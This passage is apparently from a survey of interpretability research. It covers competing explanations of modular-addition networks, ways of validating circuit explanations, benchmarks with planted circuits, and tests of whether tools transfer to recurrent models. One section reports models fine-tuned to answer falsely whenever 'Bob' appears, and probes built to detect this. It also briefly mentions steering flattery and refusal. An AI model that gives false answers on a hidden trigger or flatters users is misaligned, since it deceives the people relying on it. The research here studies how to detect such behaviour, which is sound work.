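Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reached a different conclusion about networks that combine permutations of five or six objects. They reported that the networks sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of related permutations. With five objects, for example, one coset contains the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 2. If b moves object 1 to place 4, and a moves whatever is in place 4 to place 2, then doing b and then a gives a member of this coset. A few such facts are enough to identify the result.

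The two accounts are hard to tell apart from embeddings alone. A permutation can be written as a 5×5 table of zeros and ones that shows where each object goes, so each entry records whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. The 4×4 matrices contain the same information in different coordinates. Finding these matrices in a network therefore supports both accounts equally. The accounts differ in what the network does with the information next.

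Interventions did not settle the question either. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the coset interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. They concluded that such interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. Stander and colleagues had themselves warned that proposed mechanisms should be treated as theories until they have been tested thoroughly.

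### What the networks may have in common

Two papers from 2025 argue that the networks differ less than these accounts suggest.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the answer is the number the cosets share.

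Prime numbers such as 59 and 113 have no factors other than 1 and themselves. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. Modulo 7, the neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, but 4 and 5 at frequency 2. If one neuron is active when the answer is 0, 1 or 2, and another is active when it is 1, 4 or 5, both are active only when the answer is 1.

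They also proved a formula for how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough. With six frequencies modulo 113, there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Eight frequencies are enough modulo 1,130. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus.

This description covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Over a wide range of training settings, the group could replace neurons with the predicted waves without losing accuracy, though later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. The group can't explain why some single-layer networks without trainable embeddings learn every possible frequency, while adding embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a few.

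McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement in different ways without changing the basic method. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. The description covers both because it omits the details on which they differ, so we can't use it to predict which sums will be difficult for a particular network.

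Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks are practically the same, and that the Clock does not occur naturally. They examined the input to the hidden neurons. If each neuron treats a and b alike, this input depends only on the sum of the two points that represent them on the circle, and that sum lies in a disc. If the network keeps the two points separate, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions.

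The group downloaded a Clock model and a Pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance at a given frequency, which means the representation is a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. These results contradict Zhong and colleagues' description of the Clock, in which attention has already added the angles before the hidden layer. They contradict the original account less, because Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to attention and the hidden layer together.

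The paper's own measurements still show differences between transformers with fixed and trainable attention. The statistical distance between their sets of gradient-symmetricity scores is 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair of designs. The same kind of distance, applied to where neurons are most active, is 0.03 for these two designs and 0.29 for the most different pair. In transformers with trainable attention, a few neurons also contain a term in a + b, as the Clock would predict.

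Part of the disagreement is about what makes two algorithms the same. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza algorithm by its pattern of output scores, whatever circuit produces it, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare intermediate activations. Two networks can be similar by one standard but not the other.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the comparison to multiplication. Earlier researchers had broken the embeddings of multiplication networks into the same waves as for addition, and every frequency seemed to matter. The paper attributes this to the choice of waves. Modulo 7, every non-zero number is a power of 3. For instance, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so multiplying them adds the exponents to give 3⁶, which is 1. With the numbers arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network's method turns out to be addition again, this time of exponents. Researchers could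 run the original tool on multiplication, but they had to adapt it to the task to find this simple structure.

### Swapping intermediate results

Causal abstraction, a theory developed by Geiger and colleagues, precisely defines what it means for a network to run a given algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a series of named quantities and specifies which activations hold each one, then tests this match by activation patching, as in the Leela experiments. If every patch has the effect the algorithm predicts, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

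Suppose the proposed algorithm computes s = a + b modulo 7 and then outputs s. Copying the activations for s from a run on 2 + 2 into a run on 3 + 5 should change the answer from 1 to 4. Clock and Pizza networks should both pass this test, because the sum determines the answer in both.

If the algorithm also has to predict the scores, a Pizza network should fail. At frequency 1, activations copied from 2 + 2 would give the answer 4 a score of 1, while activations copied from 0 + 4 would give it only 0.22. Adding a − b to the algorithm as a second quantity would fix this. The result therefore depends on how much detail the researcher requires the algorithm to predict, which the theory does not specify.

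Passing such a test is also necessary but not sufficient to show that a network implements a proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a network can align with an algorithm without implementing it.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

*Compact Proofs* judges an explanation by whether it shortens the proof of a network's accuracy. On modular addition, running the network on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 and counting the correct answers proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works.

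If a network followed the Clock exactly, its scores would depend only on a + b − c, so 113 values would replace the roughly 1.4 million scores for all combinations of a, b and c. Real networks follow it only approximately, so a proof also has to bound everything the formula leaves out, such as the remaining 5% of the variance in Nanda and colleagues' network. If that remainder could be larger than the right answer's lead over the other answers, the proof can't guarantee that the network answers correctly.

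A proof can also distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. In a Pizza network, the right answer's lead at a given frequency shrinks when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. A proof based on the same lead for every pair would fail, so the lead used in the proof would have to depend on a − b.

Wu and colleagues applied the standard to networks that combine permutations of five objects. For roughly half of the networks, they proved tight bounds on accuracy in much less time than checking every pair would take. They failed to do so for the rest, and this led them to discover that their explanation was incomplete.

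Wu and colleagues consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, because a false one can't yield a valid proof. A loose bound is only weak evidence against it, since a better proof might exist. Interventions are better at refuting an explanation than confirming it, so Wu and colleagues recommend using both methods.

### When several explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual methods can't single out one explanation. According to Sun and Toneva's summary, this result applies both to researchers who look for a candidate algorithm in the network and to those who find an important circuit first and then interpret it. A circuit can fit several algorithms, and an algorithm can also fit several circuits.

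Modular addition has more than one kind of this ambiguity, but only the choice between the Clock and the Pizza is a disagreement about what a particular network computes. The two predict different scores, so measurements can distinguish them. Adding angles and multiplying rotation matrices are the same calculation in different notation, so no experiment or proof could favour one over the other. Approximate cosets are a more general description that fits both the Clock and the Pizza.

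Some researchers don't expect a single, complete explanation, although they aren't replying directly to Méloux and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues look for a shared template and accept that its implementations vary. Zhong and colleagues recommend mapping which algorithms appear under which training conditions. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world. They prefer a theory that gives up some detail for insight and makes testable predictions. They mainly discuss how networks learn, but their argument also applies to explanations of trained networks.

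The level of detail a researcher needs depends on what they want to predict. The general account based on approximate cosets is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. To predict which sums a network will get wrong after losing all but one circle, a researcher needs to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

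Sun and Toneva propose comparing two networks without first explaining either. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so their method, Congruity, works with samples:

1. Find the components that matter for the behaviour in each network.
2. Create variants of each network by changing only the components that don't matter. The variants should keep the original interpretation.
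3. For each network, check whether its own variant or the other network has more similar activations. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear formula can convert each into the other.
4. Repeat with new variants and count how often a network's own variant is closer.

If a network's own variant wins about half the time, the two networks are indistinguishable and the score is near 1. If it always wins, the score is 0. Winning 190 of 200 comparisons would give a score of 0.1.

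Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers they had programmed with known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Different algorithms based on sorting scored 0.43 on average with one another, but only 0.01 with algorithms based on counting. The method can therefore also detect partial similarity.

They then tried it on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

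They did not test modular addition, where congruity would probably treat the torus and the disc as different because it requires linear conversion in both directions. A linear formula turns the torus into the disc by adding the two points together, and for Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues this is enough to place both in one family. But no formula can turn the disc back into the torus, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 land on the same point of the disc.

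Two Clock networks could also fail the test if they used different frequencies. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all the inputs, so no linear formula converts one into the other. Each network's variants would stay closer to it than to the other network, and the score would be near 0. Relabelling the numbers can line up one frequency from each network, but usually not all five at once. Chughtai and colleagues would say that both networks use the same algorithm and differ only in an arbitrary choice made during training.

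## Testing a tool before using it on a new kind of network

Sun and Toneva first tested their comparison method on transformers they had programmed themselves, then applied it to language models. They knew which algorithm each programmed transformer ran, so they could see when the method was wrong. Networks trained on modular addition can't provide this check because researchers have studied them thoroughly but still disagree about what they do.

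Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, pointed out that even with the huge datasets neuroscientists hope for, nobody could tell whether their conclusions were correct. So they tried popular neuroscience methods on a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level and can run any experiment on. The methods found structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

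Checking a tool against a known answer for one network shows whether the tool is right about that network, but not whether it will still work on a network built differently. Researchers have tested this separately by applying tools used on transformers to recurrent language models.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that change each item of a sequence separately become layers of hidden neurons, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

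One program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network gets there in two steps:

1. A layer of hidden neurons marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head at each position averages the marks up to that point.

The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions of the network's activations, so anyone can look up where a variable is stored. In this network, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input and the other two hold the marks and the fractions. Researchers can then run a probe or an intervention and compare the result with the program.

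Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and their variables never share dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to pack many variables into a smaller space. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix that squeezes the activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14 to perform as well as before. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. The cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed at about 0.8.

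The mismatch came from how the network stored each number's place in the sorted list. The compiled network used one dimension per place, so the third of five places was 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The compressed network seemed to store the place as a single quantity, even though its training had penalized both wrong answers and differences from the compiled network at every layer. The program still gave the right outputs, but researchers could no longer use it as an exact answer key for the network's internal steps.

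### Planting a circuit by training

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained transformers to follow a circuit chosen in advance. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. The collection contains 86 small networks, and they used 16 of these, each with a simple algorithmic task, for their main comparison of methods.

The training procedure assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. It then replaces one component's activations with those from a run on another input, makes the same swap in the program, and penalizes the network if the two outputs differ.

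This still allows unassigned components to influence the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does exactly that, but one unassigned component adds x and another subtracts it. The output is right, and swapping the assigned component's activation has the predicted effect. But at x = 1, if the component that adds x gets its activation from a run on x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

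Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping unassigned components during training and penalizing any change this caused in the output. After this training, swapping any component of the planted circuit changed the output practically every time on 11 of the 16 tasks. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time on any task, and almost never on most tasks.

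When the group set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the planted circuits had large effects. On one task, zeroing the median such component changed the output 75% of the time. The planted circuits may therefore not be an entirely correct answer key. But many researchers distrust zeroing because it can push a network into a state that no real input would produce.

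### How well five search methods recovered the circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC intervenes on connections and discards those with little effect. Two versions of subnetwork probing, one for components and one for connections, learn which parts can be switched off without spoiling the output. Edge attribution patching saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A refined version combines gradients from several points to make this estimate more accurate.

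The group scored each method by how well it ranked connections in the planted circuit above the others. The table compares ACDC with the other four. The last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen task beats the other method's score on another randomly chosen task, so 50% means no difference:

| Other method | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
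| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Refined edge attribution patching | 0.10 | 56% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.03 | 54% |

ACDC clearly beat the first two. The group also calls it substantially better than the connection version of subnetwork probing, but its 54% chance of beating that method is too close to 50% to count as even a small effect on the scale in the paper's appendix. Three of the five methods did about equally well. On one task, deciding whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, ACDC did worse than every method except plain edge attribution patching, and the group doesn't know why.

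Earlier researchers had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. They had mostly judged the methods against circuits that people found by hand. A popular one is GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues measured the components of GPT-2 on this task and found that some outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. A method could therefore score worse for correctly including those outside components.

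Planting a circuit can also distort the comparison. The planted networks had very small gradients, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they made no errors, and edge attribution patching relies on gradients. They argue that a method that fails on their small networks won't give faithful results on large language models either, but that doesn't necessarily hold if the method failed because of how they trained the networks.

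### Are planted circuits easier to find?

One objection to these tests is that a designed mechanism may be easier to find than one that training produced, and the evidence mostly supports this. ACDC did at least as well on compiled networks as on networks with planted circuits for almost all tasks when scored on components, and for all but five when scored on connections.

Circuits in ordinary networks are probably even harder to find. Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified circuit for indirect object identification in a small transformer. Swapping the median component of that circuit changed the answer 99% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the median component of the published circuit in GPT-2. GPT-2 has many more components, so each would matter less anyway, but the group suggests that the GPT-2 circuit is also more spread out or has more backup components. Either would make it harder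 to find by removing one component at a time.

The planted networks were still more realistic than the compiled ones. The group measured how accuracy fell as ACDC discarded more of each network, then compared the pattern with that of ordinary networks. The correlation was 0.80 for planted networks, 0.57 for compiled ones and 0.86 for networks trained without the penalty on unassigned components. Using the penalty to close the loophole may therefore have made the networks somewhat less realistic, although the group considers the difference too small to support a firm claim.

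For learned optimizers, the closest thing to such a test is Zheng and colleagues' attempt to recover momentum and Adam from those algorithms' outputs. A stricter test would use swaps to train a recurrent optimizer to follow a written rule with a known momentum timescale and clipping threshold, then check whether fixed-point analysis and update functions recover both. It would also need optimizers trained to follow plain gradient descent, for which the measured contributions from past gradients should be close to zero.

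### Recurrent language models as a test of transfer

Researchers developed most current interpretability tools on transformers. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models, which carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next instead of using standard attention. By 2024, they performed about as well as transformers of the same size, so researchers wanted to know whether the tools would work on recurrent models too.

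A Mamba layer first combines nearby tokens with a convolution. A module called a selective state-space model then updates the state, using the input to determine what to keep. A separate gate, similar to those in a GRU, scales the result. RWKV updates its state with a form of linear attention.

### Steering and reading out predictions

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) started with steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. To find the vector, they gave a model pairs of multiple-choice prompts. One prompt in each pair included the answer that showed a behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, and the other included the opposite answer. The vector was the average difference in activations between the two.

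The steering method ran on recurrent models without changes, but it affected several behaviours less than it did on transformers. On Mamba, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 on a transformer trained on the same text. It hardly affected flattery or refusal in either model. The larger RWKV model also responded less than a transformer of similar size for some behaviours, though more consistently.

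Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all information from earlier tokens has to pass through their state. They adapted the method to add a vector to the state as well. Steering the state alone worked, and in one example it made RWKV generate a story about a dog in French from an English prompt. Steering the state and the activations together was only slightly more effective than steering either alone, possibly because changing the activations already changes the state.

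The group also tried the logit lens from the Leela experiments and a variant, the tuned lens, which corrects each layer's activations with a learned linear formula before reading them out. Both lenses require layers that add their results to a running total, as the layers in Mamba, RWKV and modern transformers do. The tuned lens's predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

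In Mamba's earliest layers, however, both lenses mostly returned the current token rather than a guess at the next one. The group attributes this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. RWKV is also recurrent but did not have the problem to the same extent, so recurrence is probably not the cause. A tool can evidently fail on a new model because of a detail that has little to do with the main change in architecture.

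Probes transferred best. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer falsely whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes to read the true answer on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The best probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the matching transformer, where 1 means the probe separates true from false perfectly and 0.5 is chance. The paper's main text gives 0.52 for one of the transformer's other probes, but the scores in the appendix average 0.71. A detector meant to flag when the model was answering as "Bob" did slightly worse on Mamba than on the transformer.

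### Locating and editing facts

Mamba has no attention heads and no separate layers of hidden neurons, so a method that intervenes on those parts needs a new target. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) used activation patching to look for one.

They ran Mamba on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", to which the answer is basketball, and again with Pelé as the subject. They then copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the original answer's probability came back:

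effect = (p(patched) − p(Pelé)) / (p(Jordan) − p(Pelé))

If basketball has a probability of 0.8 in the first run and 0.1 in the second, and patching raises it to 0.45, the effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, the effects were large at the last token of the subject in early to middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers, as they are in transformers. In transformers, the hidden neurons have most of their effect at the subject, and attention has most of its effect at the end of the prompt. The output of Mamba's state-space module behaved like attention. Sen Sharma and colleagues found no counterpart to the hidden neurons, because no component had strong effects at the subject and weak ones later.

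This mattered for editing. An existing method, ROME, changes a fact by altering one matrix that feeds the hidden neurons' results back into the model. Let k be the matrix's input when the model reads "Emmanuel Macron", and let v be an output that would make the model name England as his country. The simplest suitable change to the matrix W is

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

The new matrix maps k to v and gives the same output as before for any input at right angles to k. ROME is also meant to leave related facts unchanged, such as that Joe Biden is president of the United States.

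Since Mamba doesn't have this matrix, the researchers tried three others in every layer. The gate's matrix looked the most promising by analogy because its effects, though weak, were concentrated at the subject and its output bypasses the state-space module. Editing it worked in many layers but suddenly became less reliable in some of the middle ones. Editing the matrix that produces the whole layer's output worked best, even though that matrix was heavily involved at both places. Choosing the part most similar to its transformer counterpart would therefore have meant editing the second-best matrix.

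One form of linearization carried over to Mamba with about the same limits as in transformers. The researchers replaced the model's step from a subject to its answer with a linear formula built from derivatives averaged over five examples. The formula got more than half of the answers right for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in a transformer of similar size. In both models, it did badly on kinds of fact with many possible answers.

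Attention knock-out, which blocks information from one chosen token to another in a transformer, carried over only partly to Mamba. Mamba mixes information from earlier tokens into its state through several nonlinear steps, which makes it hard to remove one token's contribution afterwards. The researchers could replace a token's contribution with an average, but this hid the token from all later tokens at once. The results still suggested that information flows similarly in Mamba and in transformers. But because the intervention also changed every token between the hidden one and the last, the researchers could not make strong claims about the last token's role.

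Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that both architectures recall facts at the end of a subject's name because they process text from left to right and can't identify the subject any earlier. If so, future left-to-right models should do the same, whatever their architecture, and findings about where in the text a computation happens could transfer even to models that perform it with different parts.

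### Finding a circuit in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tried to find the circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They chose the smallest Mamba model that did the task well, which had 370 million parameters and was about 96% accurate.

The researchers had to adapt edge attribution patching to Mamba's components, using a version that accounts for token positions. They call the result initial evidence that circuit methods work well for Mamba, but worked out only part of the mechanism.

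The basic form of this method was also the weakest of the five that Gupta and colleagues tested on planted circuits in transformers. That comparison may have been unfair to it, and the Mamba version is different. Still, because the method can miss the right circuit in a transformer, a plausible circuit it finds in Mamba needs a separate check. Testing the method on a Mamba model with a planted circuit would provide one.

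### Judging an explanation without an answer key

Nobody has an answer key for the networks that researchers most want to understand. A large survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes judging explanations of such networks on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts that a method rates as important really have large effects? | Compare the ratings with interventions |
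| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Measure how much variation in the activations it leaves unexplained |
| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat with new random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Do the identified parts produce the behaviour? | Remove them, then keep only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask people to predict the model's outputs with and without it |

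For causal validity, Barez and colleagues define two main scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the parts) / (normal performance)

Necessity and sufficiency can differ completely. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, removing one doesn't change the behaviour, so its necessity is 0. Keeping only that copy preserves the behaviour, so its sufficiency is 1. A researcher who measured only necessity would miss both copies. The survey also recommends comparing the results with those for random sets of parts of the same size, and checking that an intervention doesn't affect other behaviours just as much.

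Researchers can measure all five dimensions without knowing the true mechanism, so the framework can be used on real networks, but a false explanation might also score well. In one such case, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that interventions seemed to support an explanation they knew was false. A method deserves more trust if it has also passed a test where the true mechanism is known.

The survey acknowledges that its measures are only one possible choice, that its thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies. Current practice is far from this standard, as the Mamba studies show. For example, Sen Sharma and colleagues examined one Mamba model and one transformer, so their results can't show whether a Mamba model trained from a different random start would store facts in the same places.

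### Expert routing and other changes of design

Barez and colleagues say that interpretability tools have carried over to recurrent models and to models that combine images and text "with varying success", but that it is still an open question which findings are specific to transformers. Some kinds of network make even the usual measurements awkward. For example, many experiments measure the probability of the next token, but diffusion language models fill in several positions at a time and refine them repeatedly.

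Interventions are also harder to interpret in many current transformers, which replace each layer of hidden neurons with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts. When a researcher patches an activation, routers in later layers may choose different experts. The output then changes partly because of the new activation and partly because different experts processed it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

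One remedy would be to repeat the intervention while forcing the later routers to keep their original choices. The difference between the two results would show how much the change in routing contributed. Sen Sharma and colleagues used similar reasoning when they restored an activation in Mamba while holding one path at its old values.

Routing also causes problems for any method based on derivatives, including linearization. A tiny change in an activation can make one expert overtake another in the router's ranking, which makes the output jump. The derivative just before that point does not reflect the jump. VeLO is a milder case, because its LSTM changes the update rule smoothly.

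The number of experts adds to the difficulty. If a router selects 8 of 256 experts, there are about 400 trillion possible selections in one layer. Each token uses only one of these selections, so a circuit found for some inputs may not exist for others.

### When researchers study a stand-in

Some tools avoid a network's complexity by training a simpler model to imitate its internal activations. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, reconstructs a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then look for mechanisms among these features.

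Barez and colleagues warn that the stand-in may reproduce the original's outputs by a different method. The stand-in could contain a circuit that the original doesn't have, or be missing one that the original has. Failing to find a mechanism for deception in the stand-in would therefore not show that the original has none.

The compressed sorting network shows that this can happen even in a very small model. It gave almost the same answers as the original, and its training rewarded matching the original's activations in every layer, but it stored a key variable differently. The researchers could trace the difference only because they had written the program. A formula distilled from a learned optimizer is also a stand-in, but it is less constrained to match the original, because Zheng and colleagues fitted theirs only to the optimizer's inputs and outputs.

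The survey suggests testing stand-ins with the same kind of swaps that Gupta and colleagues used in training. A researcher would change a feature in the stand-in, make the corresponding change in the original, and check that both outputs change in the same way. The 3x + 2 example shows that the test would also have to change the parts of the original that the stand-in leaves out, and confirm that the original's output stays the same.
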